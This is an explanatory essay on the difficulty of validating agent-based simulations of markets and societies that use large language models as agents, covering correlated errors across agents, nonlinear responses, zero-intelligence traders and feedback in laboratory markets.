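# Why simulations of markets and societies with many agents are hard to validate

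## What these simulations are and what it means to validate one

An agent-based model is a computer simulation that specifies how individual agents act and interact, and computes what the population does. The agents can represent households, traders, voters or firms. Social scientists have used such models since the early 1970s, mostly to study outcomes that no single person decides, such as segregated neighbourhoods, polarised electorates and financial instability. For most of that time, programmers wrote each agent's behaviour as a short list of rules. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead let a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, make the agents' decisions. The literature is growing fast. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of the design choices in such simulations, reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation"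 on March 31, 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year.

### One simple run

*Segregation*, a small model in the library of the NetLogo programming environment, has all the usual parts of an agent-based model. It follows the economist Thomas Schelling's work on housing patterns. The program scatters roughly equal numbers of orange and blue agents at random over a grid, at most one to a square. Each agent follows a single rule, which is to move to a free square nearby if fewer than 30% of its neighbours share its colour. Every move changes the mix of neighbours around both the old square and the new one, so it may give other agents a reason to move, and their moves may set off more. The program runs until no agent has a reason to move. It also tracks the average percentage of same-colour neighbours across the grid, which starts at about 50%, because the colours are mixed at random, and ends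 at about 70%.

The rule specifies only the 30%, and each agent applies it only to its own surroundings. The individual level is what a single agent does, and the aggregate level is what an observer measures over the whole population. Here that measure is an average share of neighbours, but elsewhere it might be a price or the share of people who hold an opinion. The 70% is an emergent outcome, meaning an aggregate pattern that arises from interaction and that no one wrote into any single agent.

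Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe each run as a sufficiency theorem, meaning that if the agents start in given states and behave in given ways, the population will be in a particular state after a certain number of interactions. Each run establishes this for only one random starting arrangement, so a modeller has to run the program many times with different random numbers to find out whether the outcome is typical.

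### When a language model replaces the rule

To rebuild this model with LLM agents, which are simulated agents whose decisions a large language model generates from a prompt, a programmer would delete the 30% rule and give each agent a prompt instead. The prompt is a passage of text that describes who the agent is (its persona, with an age, a job and some opinions), what has happened to it so far (its memory) and what surrounds it now. The LLM returns a few words about what such a person would do, and the program converts the answer into a move on the grid.

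The best-known early system, Generative Agents (2023), put twenty-five LLM agents in a small virtual town, where they kept daily routines, made plans and formed relationships. Its successors are much larger. AgentSociety simulates movement, social contact and economic activity in a city with more than 10,000 LLM agents, and SocioVerse explores policy interventions using a synthetic population built from a pool of profiles associated with 10 million real users (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, 2026). One 15-step run in *SocioVerse2* (2026), with 19,235 agents, took about 275,000 calls to a language model.

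LLM agents are attractive because they can argue, pass on gossip and react to news that the programmer never thought of. An agent on the grid can only count colours, and social scientists had long objected that agents of this sort leave out beliefs, memory and storytelling, as Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recount in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

The drawback is that nobody can read the agent's decision rule. With the grid, anyone can find the 30%, change it to 40% and see what happens. In an LLM, the corresponding rule, if there is a stable one, is spread over billions of numerical parameters, and the same prompt can produce different answers. The agent's own explanation doesn't reliably reveal the rule either. An agent that moves house and gives the local school as its reason may have decided because of the school, or only because of the neighbours'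 colour. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) calls this problem underspecification, meaning that many different hidden decision rules can produce equally plausible text.

LLM agents are also unreliable at some things that a written rule does easily. *SocioVerse2* reports that LLM agents reproduced the emergent dynamics of classic agent-based models in most of the tasks tested. They were less consistent when the task needed exact arithmetic, such as calculating the gaps between cars in a traffic model, or fine continuous control, such as adjusting the headings of birds in a flock.

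### Verification, calibration, validation

A figure like 70% can mislead for quite different reasons, and modellers have separate words for the checks.

Verification means checking whether the code does what its author intended. If a mistake in the code makes agents ignore half of their neighbours, the program will still print a percentage, which may look reasonable. Larooij and Törnberg note that researchers who tried to replicate older agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that some published findings turned out to come from software bugs.

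Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits data. A modeller studying a city with 80% same-colour neighbours could raise the threshold until the program also gives 80%. That match is not evidence for the model, because the modeller chose the threshold to produce it. Evidence has to come from data that the fitting did not use.

Validation means testing whether a simulation represents its real target well enough for a stated use. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, asks modellers to specify the accuracy they need before they start building the model, or very soon after, and to establish validity separately for each question they want it to answer. A model that gives good results under many conditions may still be invalid under others. Sargent uses the term operational validation for checking whether a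 model's output is accurate enough for its purpose across the whole range of situations in which someone intends to use it.

### Three uses, and the evidence each one needs

Someone who wants to forecast how segregated a city will be in ten years needs a model with a record of correct forecasts on data its builders had not seen. Why the model works is secondary. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which compares LLM agents with human data, accepts that aggregate agreement between the two may be informative for a limited forecast under conditions close to those of the comparison.

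Simulations that use LLMs are hard to test on unseen data, because the outcome may already be in the text the LLM was trained on. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that even after researchers remove identifying details, an LLM can sometimes infer which event the prompt describes and use information about the result from its training. Taillandier and colleagues consider precise forecasts from off-the-shelf LLMs, such as election forecasts, methodologically unsupported at present.

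When a model is used to explain a mechanism, its internal workings have to be right. Schelling's model shows, without data from any city, that a mild preference for similar neighbours is sufficient to produce strong segregation. But it does not show that such preferences produced the segregation of any actual city, since other individual rules can lead to the same pattern (modellers call this equifinality). Larooij and Törnberg report that critics object to the model because it disregards structural racism and redlining, the refusal of mortgages in certain districts. To show that a rule did produce a city's segregation, a researcher needs evidence about the rule itself, such as records of when real households move. This is a problem for LLM agents, because nobody can inspect the rule they follow. Taillandier and colleagues would therefore reserve explanatory work for hybrid models, in which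 explicit rules govern most of the simulation and the LLM handles a limited part. They also want researchers to show that the LLM explains something a simple rule would not.

Simulations are also used to predict the effects of interventions. A city council considering a rent subsidy wants to know what would happen under a policy it has never tried, and a good fit to past aggregates is only weak evidence that a simulation can predict this. The agents have to change their behaviour in the right way when their circumstances change, and the model has to include what the policy acts on. The coloured grid has no rents, so it can't represent a rent subsidy. Li and Tao find the same defect in many LLM societies that consist mainly of agents exchanging messages. Real interventions often work through incentives, institutions or what people get to see. For example, a platform might slow the spread of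 false stories, or an authority might raise the chance of an audit. A simulation made of conversation can represent such a change only as an extra instruction in the prompt, if at all, so it may miss a real effect or produce a false one.

### Two targets

Most of the literature simulates human populations, with LLMs standing in for people, and compares the results with human data. But LLM agents now also interact with one another outside the laboratory, and some researchers study populations of AI agents for their own sake. Li and Tao cite reports that tens of thousands of agents on Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, produced governance structures, token economies and a religion.

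What counts as an error depends on the target of the simulation. LLM agents tend to be more polite than people, which is a defect in a simulation of a human electorate and may invalidate any conclusion about polarisation, but is a finding in a study of how AI agents treat each other. A simulation of the AI population should be checked for whether its agents run on the same models, with the same prompts, tools and opportunities for contact, as the agents in the real system. Problems arise when a result about one target is applied to the other. For example, a religion on Moltbook may be a genuine event among LLM agents and still be very weak evidence about how people found religions.

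### How researchers have validated them so far

Larooij and Törnberg systematically reviewed this practice. They searched Scopus in March 2025, found 209 papers, followed up reference lists, and kept the 35 studies in which several LLM agents interact and the stated aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. Of these, 15 relied on subjective assessment alone, and 22 used it as their main method. Subjective assessment includes asking people whether a conversation seems human, and the researchers' own observation that an outcome resembles a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber. Some studies used an LLM as the judge, and at worst a model assessed the plausibility of its own output. Roughly half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based modelling.

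Most of the 35 relied on a single run, so nobody can tell whether their results are stable properties of the simulation or accidents of that run. Cost is part of the reason they used only one. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a modest simulation with 100 agents, each having 10 interactions per step, over 100 steps. It needs 100,000 calls to the LLM, which cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the second figure as half a million dollars, which doesn't match their own prices.) The same exercise on the coloured grid costs almost nothing.

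They conclude that believability can serve as a first plausibility check but is not, on its own, evidence of operational validity. Untrained raters are poor at telling machine text from human text, so passing their inspection is a weak test. Researchers who measure the difference tend to find that LLM agents write at greater length, more politely and more articulately than people do. Writing style is also often irrelevant to what a simulation is for. A simulation of how a recommendation algorithm spreads posts needs agents that share posts as people do, however they write. Taillandier and colleagues cite a recent version of the Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human participant 73% of the time. That test measured conversation, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would behave as a tenant, a voter or a trader.

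The review's counts are only a rough guide, because one person classified all the papers and the field has grown a great deal since March 2025. Wu and colleagues found a related weakness in the 21 studies they reviewed. Most of the studies compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents differed from one another as much as people do. Most of those that checked found less variety than in human populations.

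### From the agents to the aggregate, and back

Testing each agent individually against real people might avoid these problems. But if every agent is accurate, is the aggregate accurate too? And if the aggregate matches reality, does that show that the agents are accurate?

The second inference can fail even without any interaction. If one person votes yes and another votes no, a simulation that gets both of them wrong still gets the total right. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes a similar case in which researchers gave an LLM fuller profiles of the people it was simulating. The predicted distribution of answers moved closer to the true one, but the share of individuals whose answers the LLM got right fell.

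The first inference looks safer but is also uncertain. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites "digital twins", LLM agents that imitate particular survey respondents using rich personal data. They reached 87.7% of the human ceiling for individual accuracy, but their answers varied markedly less than those of the people they imitated. A test of a single agent also uses a situation that the tester has chosen. In a running simulation, the other agents create the situation, so one agent's small mistake changes what its neighbours respond to, and their responses change what it faces next. Whether accurate agents produce an accurate population therefore depends on how their remaining errors combine.

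## When individual errors average out and when they do not

Errors combine most simply when agents never interact. Suppose 1,000 simulated households each state what they will spend on groceries this week, and a researcher uses the average as a forecast. An agent's error is the difference between its answer and what the household it represents actually spends. Part of that error may be independent, meaning it is unrelated to the other agents' errors. The rest is shared error, which many agents make in the same direction.

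### The average of many agents

Three numbers determine how wrong the average is likely to be. The bias b is the mean error, so b is $5 if the agents overstate spending by $5 on average. The spread s is the standard deviation of the individual errors. The correlation r measures how closely two agents' errors move together. It is 0 if one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

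To get the error of the average, add up the N individual errors and divide by N. This leaves the bias at b. The variance of the sum contains s² for each of the N agents, plus rs² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different agents. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average, s²(r + (1 − r)/N), and adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Only the part divided by N shrinks as the population grows. The rest of the aggregate error, b² + rs², is the error floor, which adding agents does not reduce.

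Suppose there are N = 1,000 agents with no bias (b = 0), and their errors have a standard deviation of s = $10. The typical error of the average (the square root of the formula) is $0.32 if the errors are independent, but about $4.50 if their correlation r is 0.2. With that correlation, the average is as accurate as one from N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent agents, or about five. This number can never exceed 1/r, so a million agents would also be equivalent to about five.

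| Correlation r | Typical error, 100 agents | Typical error, 1,000 agents | Independent agents that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $0.32 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | $1.41 | $1.05 | 91 |
| 0.2 | $4.56 | $4.48 | 5 |
| 0.9 | $9.49 | $9.49 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by comparing two agents, more than triples the error of the 1,000.

Repeating a simulation does not reveal an error that its agents share. For example, the agents may all err too high on groceries and too low on rent. Across many questions, these errors appear as a correlation between agents, but on any single question they act exactly like a bias. New random numbers change only the independent part of each agent's error, so the runs agree closely with each other around the wrong value. A researcher can find the shared error that remains after averaging only by comparing the average with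 outside data.

Errors can also cancel when agents make choices instead of stating numbers. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) gives an example with two kinds of diner. One orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but switches to steak if the restaurant adds frogs' legs, which this diner never wants. The other does the reverse. Both are irrational by the usual definition, since an unwanted dish shouldn't change the choice between the other two. But if there are equal numbers of each, the kitchen's totals are the same as if half the diners always preferred chicken and half always preferred steak. Caliari and Petri prove that an irrational population can produce the same totals as a rational one if, and only if, the preferences in the rational one are sufficiently uncorrelated. In the example, if orders split 51 to 49 in favor of the same dish on both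 menus, at least 2% of the diners must be rational.

### Agents that run on the same model

A society of LLM agents often runs on a single model, called separately for each agent with a different persona. If training has led the model to overestimate what pensioners spend on food, every simulated pensioner is likely to overspend. Personas make the agents differ from one another, but they don't correct the model's errors about each kind of person.

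Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the shared part of the error. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi problems, questions whose answers people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. They scored each answer by how many powers of ten it was off, and split the error into the part common to all of a model's answers to a question and the part that varied between answers. For the median model, the common part made up 0.906 of the error variance. By the formula above, thirty agents were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7% compared with a single agent. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

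The agents in these teams did not influence one another. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's mean error on a question, the remaining errors of two teammates were practically uncorrelated. The answers were therefore independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong value. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards roughly a million, but this pattern explains only about 17% of the error that teammates shared.

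Making LLM agents more varied reduced a team's error only slightly, if at all. Raising the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers more than four times as dispersed but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6% lower than teams built from one model each, but were not significantly better than the best of the five alone. Letting the agents debate removed 93% of their disagreement without changing the error they shared.

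Shared error also makes a researcher overconfident. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had an LLM agent read the same synthetic document repeatedly and report an estimate each time. The errors had a correlation of 0.719 across readings. Someone who treats such reports as independent will narrow the range of uncertainty with each new one. In Bara's experiment, that range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32.

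Using agents from several companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, 71 of them through a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two of those 71 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even after accounting for company and architecture, so better models may not solve the problem.

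*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. All three models put the probability of "yes" too high. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but can't separate them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that level of correlation, adding more judges would never raise the total above about 2.6 votes. Human annotators shared errors too, but less, with corresponding figures between 4.0 and 5.8.

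These numbers do not carry over directly to simulated households. The tasks have correct answers, while a simulated person can only be wrong about what a particular human would do. A hard question also misleads many people at once, so some of the correlation comes from the question. Most of the models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and Fortuna and Bertalanič turned extended reasoning off in theirs. I would not assume r = 0.9 for an artificial electorate. But every correlation reported here is well above 0.2, the level at which 1,000 agents are worth only five independent ones, so researchers who assume independence need to give evidence for it.

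Evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave many models 100 open-ended requests and found that the answers were similar both within and across models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts was too easy a test, and that the study had no human baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes a human baseline. It represents each answer as a vector and measures similarity on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Average similarity was 0.857 for answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.657 for human answers. This supports the original finding, but similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar decisions.

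### Curved responses

Agents usually act on what they perceive, and independent errors in perception can average out even when the resulting errors in action do not. Suppose a household that expects inflation of x percent moves x² dollars out of savings. Inflation is 4%, so a household that knows this moves $16. Now suppose half the households expect 3% and the other half expect 5%. Their beliefs are right on average, but half move $9 and half move $25, so the average is $17 instead of $16, no matter how many households there are.

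The extra dollar comes from the curvature of the response. Let A be the response function, g the true signal and e an agent's misperception, with mean zero and variance v. For small misperceptions,

A(g + e) ≈ A(g) + A′(g)e + A″(g)e²/2

where A′ is the slope of the response and A″ its curvature. Averaged over many agents, the middle term vanishes because e averages to zero. The last term becomes A″v/2, because e² averages to v. In the example A″ = 2 and v = 1, which gives the extra dollar. If the response is a straight line, A″ is zero and the misperceptions do cancel.

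Real households also misperceive inflation, so $17 may be the correct figure and $16 the error of a modeller who replaced everyone with one average household. Validation therefore has to check whether the simulated agents' perceptions are as noisy as those of the people they represent. If they are more or less noisy, the aggregate is off by half the curvature of the response rule times the difference in variance, even when the average perception and the rule itself are exactly right.

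This error is the gap between the average response of a whole population and the response of a single average agent that sees the true signal. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, worked out how it depends on population size. Itkin wanted to replace expensive LLM agents with simple formulas fitted to a few thousand of their decisions. The main test used decisions by a DeepSeek model playing households in EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household decides every month whether to work and how much to consume.

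If every agent sees the same global signal, such as one published inflation rate, the difference between the agents' average behavior and that of the average agent falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, whatever the shape of the response. The average agent receives the same signal, so the difference comes only from the agents' independent noise.

With private signals, each agent sees its own noisy version. The random part of the error still falls as 1/√N, but the curvature part stays at A″v/2. The two are equal in size at a population of about

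4A′²/(A″²v)

and beyond that point more agents bring little improvement. The fitted consumption response was nearly straight, so the formula puts this point at about 25,000 agents. The work response levels off sharply, which puts it at about 29. As expected, the error for work was already flat at 100 agents and stayed at 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, all the way to 3,200.

Community signals produce shared errors, as in the grocery example. All members of a community see the same distorted signal, as they might if a platform showed each group its own feed, so each community is one independent draw, however many agents it contains. If the number of communities is fixed, adding agents cannot reduce the error below a certain floor. For consumption, this floor fell as one over the square root of the number of communities. For work, curvature made the error fall more slowly, so going from 5 communities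 to 80 divided it by only about 1.9 instead of the four expected from the square-root rule.

Itkin proves the mathematics, which is elementary. The experimental support is good but narrower. All five of Itkin's advance predictions held for consumption, but two of the five failed for work, and Itkin explained those failures by curvature only afterwards. A further test used 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. In 12 of them, the error under a global signal averaged out, the community floor appeared, and a model that treated each community separately removed most of that floor. Whether private noise averaged out depended on how curved each model's response was. The figure of 29 is rough, since reading the turning point off the simulated errors gives about 140 for the same DeepSeek decisions. The large populations also consisted of fitted formulas, so nobody has yet observed thousands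 of live LLM agents reaching these floors.

A researcher therefore can't choose one population size that is safe for every decision. With the same households, adding agents stopped helping only after tens of thousands for one decision, but after a few dozen for another. These figures also cover only the error within a single step. Over a longer run, each step's error enters the next step's input, where feedback can shrink or multiply it.

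### Market rules that correct the traders

The aggregate so far has been a plain average, but in many simulated institutions, rules also determine which individual actions count. Good rules can produce a nearly perfect outcome from very poor decisions.

The classic demonstration is *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993). It uses a double auction, a market in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an ask. The experimenter gives each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve.

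Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recounts how the experiment began. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, Sunder taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon. Six student buyers and six student sellers first traded by hand, and prices soon settled near the $82 to $86 predicted by economic theory. The students then wrote programs to trade, and asked their teachers for one to compete against. Gode and Sunder's entry was one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise anything.

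Twelve copies of this program achieved an efficiency of about 99%, virtually the same as the human traders. Gode and Sunder assumed that they had made a mistake and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result. They also ran a version without the budget constraint, so traders could bid above their value or ask below their cost, and prices were far more erratic. They concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, independent of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

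*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) uses a small market that helps to show why random traders do so well. Six buyers value the good at 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and six sellers have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. A seventh buyer values it at 50, and a seventh seller has a cost of 60. If the first six on each side trade, the total gain is 360. Random prices do not change this total, because the price of a trade only divides the gain between buyer and seller. When the buyer at 140 meets the seller at 30, they gain 110 between them whether the price is 35 or 135.

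The market loses value when the wrong person trades. If the buyer at 50 takes the place of the buyer at 65, the loss is 15, or about 4% of the total. Taking the place of the buyer at 140 would lose 90, but this is much less likely because the buyer at 140 can bid higher and the auction gives priority to the highest bid. Mistakes that lose more are therefore rarer, which Sunder describes as a trade-off that operates at the level of the market, although no trader makes it. In a simplified auction with repeated rounds of bidding, the expected efficiency of random traders is at least 81% even in the worst case. If the good went to buyers at random instead, efficiency could fall towards zero.

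In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat (2021) argue that the budget constraint in Gode and Sunder's experiment is actually a rule of behaviour, never to accept a losing trade, which economists call individual rationality. A real budget constraint stops a buyer from bidding more cash than she has, but a buyer with $200 could still pay $150 for something worth $100 to her. To enforce Gode and Sunder's rule, market organisers would have to know every buyer's private value and confiscate any money above it. Traders without the rule did not reach efficient outcomes, so Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the traders' behaviour matters as well as the auction's structure. They add that Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had already proved in 1975, for a more general kind of trading, that random offers lead to an efficient allocation if nobody proposes a trade that makes them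 worse off.

This objection refutes the claim that efficiency is independent of motivation. Sunder later largely accepted its description of the no-loss rule, calling the rule a weak form of individual rationality that is almost indistinguishable from a budget constraint. The more modest claim, that traders who merely refuse losses can make a double auction efficient, still holds, but only under favourable rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the assumption that traders can keep drawing new random prices, and finds that refusing losses is then not enough to make the market efficient.

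The result also doesn't cover prices. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with zero-intelligence traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 in a simple model whose traders learn from past bids and trades. Gode and Sunder had reported that prices converge to the theoretical level. Prices do get closer to it late in a period, but Brewer and colleagues show that this can happen without any learning. In their small market, the first trade can take place at any price from 30 to 140. The most eager buyers and sellers tend to trade early and leave. Once the only traders left are a buyer who will pay at most 65 and a seller who will accept at least 55, the price has to be between 55 and 65.

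To test this explanation, Brewer and colleagues built a market in which every value or cost a trader used up passed immediately to another trader, so the range of possible prices never narrowed. Human traders still converged to the predicted price, but the random traders did not. People therefore contribute something to price formation that the auction's rules can't supply, although the experiment doesn't show what.

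How strongly a good result supports a simulated market depends on which outcome is measured. Random (zero-intelligence) traders can serve as null agents, which show what appears without any modelled behaviour. If they reach 99% efficiency, then LLM traders reaching 99% is no evidence that the LLMs trade like people. Stable prices would be better evidence, as would a realistic recovery after a sudden change in supply or a realistic division of the gains, which efficiency does not measure. Zero-intelligence traders also trade in a kind of market where errors do unusually little harm, because each trader knows in advance what the good is worth to it and none reacts to past prices. When traders buy because they expect the price to rise, one trader's mistake changes the price that all the others respond to.

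## How interaction shrinks or multiplies a shared error

If most traders expect a share's price to rise, they buy, and their buying pushes the price up. Economists call this positive feedback, because the price moves in the direction traders expected. A market for pigs has negative feedback, because farmers who expect a high price raise more pigs, and the extra pigs bring the price down.

### Two markets that differ in one sign

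Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, built two laboratory markets to isolate this difference. Six people forecast the next price, and a computer calculates the actual price from their average forecast, adding a little random noise. Without the noise, the rules are:

positive feedback: price = (20/21)(average forecast + 3)

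negative feedback: price = (20/21)(123 − average forecast)

Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, either rule gives a price of (20/21) × 63 = 60. Raising the average forecast by 1 moves the price by about 0.95 in both markets, upward in one and downward in the other.

Now suppose every forecast is too high by b, meaning that people expect b more than the price that actually results. Both rules have the form price = k × forecast + c, where k is 20/21 or −20/21 and c is a constant. Once the market is at rest, the price p repeats from one period to the next and everyone forecasts p + b, so

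p = k(p + b) + c

and therefore

p = c/(1 − k) + kb/(1 − k)

The term c/(1 − k) is 60 in both markets. The other term is the shift caused by the individual error b. This shift is 20b under positive feedback and about −0.49b under negative feedback, which is roughly half the error in the opposite direction. If b is 1, the positive-feedback market settles at 80, with everyone forecasting 81, and the negative-feedback market settles at about 59.5, with everyone forecasting about 60.5.

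Suppose the price starts at 60 and people always forecast the last price plus 1. Under positive feedback, a forecast of 61 raises the price to 60.95, so the next forecast is 61.95 and the price rises again, to 61.86. Each rise is 20/21 of the one before, and the rises add up to 20. Under negative feedback, the forecast of 61 lowers the price to 59.05. The next forecast is 60.05, which brings the price back up to 59.95. The price keeps alternating between falls and rises, which mostly cancel.

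This calculation assumes that people keep adjusting their forecasts to the price while their bias stays constant. If they instead forecast 61 in every period regardless of the price, the price would be off by only 0.95 in either market. People might also notice a constant bias and correct it, but they had little reason to do so in the experiment. Under its payment formula, someone whose forecast was off by 1 earned about 2% less than the maximum, so forecasters in a market that had settled at 80 would still earn about 98% of it.

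Only the average error enters the price, so independent errors still cancel in a large population. The feedback then acts on what remains, which may be most of the error if all the agents run on one language model. A modeller who gets the strength of the feedback, k, slightly wrong can be far off about its effect, because the multiplier k/(1 − k) rises from 19 at k = 0.95 to 49 at k = 0.98. As k approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit, and near such a point some populations switch abruptly to a different state.

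### What people did in these markets

Heemeijer and colleagues ran the experiment in 2003 with 78 participants, mostly students, in seven positive-feedback and six negative-feedback markets. Each market lasted 50 periods. The participants did not know the price rules and could not see each other's forecasts.

Under negative feedback, prices fluctuated at first but settled close to 60, in most groups well before the tenth period. Under positive feedback, forecasts in most groups converged after one period, while the price swung slowly around 60 or stayed above it. By period 4, most members of every positive-feedback group had made a forecast within 5% of the actual price. Under negative feedback, this took until period 8. Participants therefore became accurate sooner in the markets whose prices stayed further from 60. Nearly everyone in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum.

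Although the participants could not communicate, their errors were also largely shared. Heemeijer and colleagues split each group's squared errors into a part due to disagreement within the group and a part due to the error of the group's average forecast. After they excluded periods with obvious slips, the error of the average made up more than 60% of the total in both kinds of market.

The formula for a constant bias doesn't describe these prices directly, because people changed their forecasts as they learned. If everyone had simply repeated the last price, both markets would have approached 60 at the same slow rate, closing 1/21 of the gap in each period. The negative-feedback markets settled faster because repeating the last price failed badly there, and people soon gave it up. Under positive feedback, it worked well enough to keep, as did extending the latest trend. LLM forecasters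 show the same broad difference between the two markets, as del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) found in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*

### When some agents know better

In most populations, some agents make a mistake and others recognize it. The better-informed agents may correct the outcome, but sometimes they have good reason to make it worse.

Economists call actions strategic complements if an increase by one agent gives others a reason to increase theirs, and strategic substitutes if it gives them a reason to decrease theirs. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) gives competing firms as an example. If rivals lower their prices, a firm often gains by lowering its own, so prices are complements. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm that expects its rivals to produce more usually gains by producing less, so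 quantities are substitutes.

Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, asked whether sophisticated or naive agents have more than their proportional effect on an economy. They found that under strategic complements it is the naive ones. A small calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose a quarter of firms charge 10 more than the equilibrium price, and the other firms know it. Each of the others does best by deviating from equilibrium by k times the average deviation, which is d. Then

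d = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × kd

so d = 2.5/(1 − 0.75k). If firms don't react to each other, k is 0 and the average is 2.5 too high, which is exactly what the naive firms contribute. With complements and k = 0.9, the average is 7.7 too high, because the sophisticated firms also charge 6.9 too much. They would lose money by charging the equilibrium price while everyone else is expensive. With substitutes and k = −0.9, they charge 1.3 too little, and the average is only 1.5 too high.

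The price level can stay too high even when no agent is naive. Fehr and Tyran (1999), in *Strategic Complementarity, Nominal Rigidity and the Non-Neutrality of Money*, describe two fully rational firms that each wrongly expect the other not to cut its price. If prices are complements, neither firm then cuts its own price by enough.

Errors that cancel across the population can also affect the outcome. In *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* (1989), Haltiwanger and Waldman compared economies where every agent's expectation is correct with economies where expectations are correct only on average. The two typically had different equilibria, and the difference grew with synergism, roughly how much agents gain by acting alike.

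Whether traders' actions are complements or substitutes can depend on how long they can resell an asset. If the asset pays out once and then becomes worthless, a trader who knows it is overpriced gains by selling. If traders can resell it for many periods, the same trader may gain by buying if the price keeps rising for a while. Fehr and Tyran cite a survey from the last two years of the stock market boom that ended in 2000, in which half of US investors thought the market was overvalued, but only a quarter of those expected it to fall.

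### Price adjustment after a monetary shock

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the argument on 76 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student played a firm and chose a price from 1 to 30 in each of 30 periods. Earnings depended on the student's own price, the average price of the other three, and the money supply. After period 15, the experimenters halved the money supply, told everyone, and handed out new payoff tables. This lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. The students could move to the new equilibrium immediately, and real earnings there were the same as before.

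Prices were complements in ten groups and substitutes in nine. Fehr and Tyran designed the payoffs so that the slope of the best reply to the others' average price had the same size in both conditions but opposite signs. The equilibrium and the payoff lost from a given forecasting error were also the same.

| After the money supply halved | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period | 6.6 above equilibrium | 1.17 below equilibrium |
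| Average expectation in the first period | 8.0 above equilibrium | 0.9 above equilibrium |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |
| Students choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |

With complements, prices took about twelve periods to return fully to equilibrium. The earlier experiment, from 1999, had 23 groups and cut the money supply to a third. In the first period after the cut, students with complements lost 65% of their equilibrium income, while students with substitutes lost 18%.

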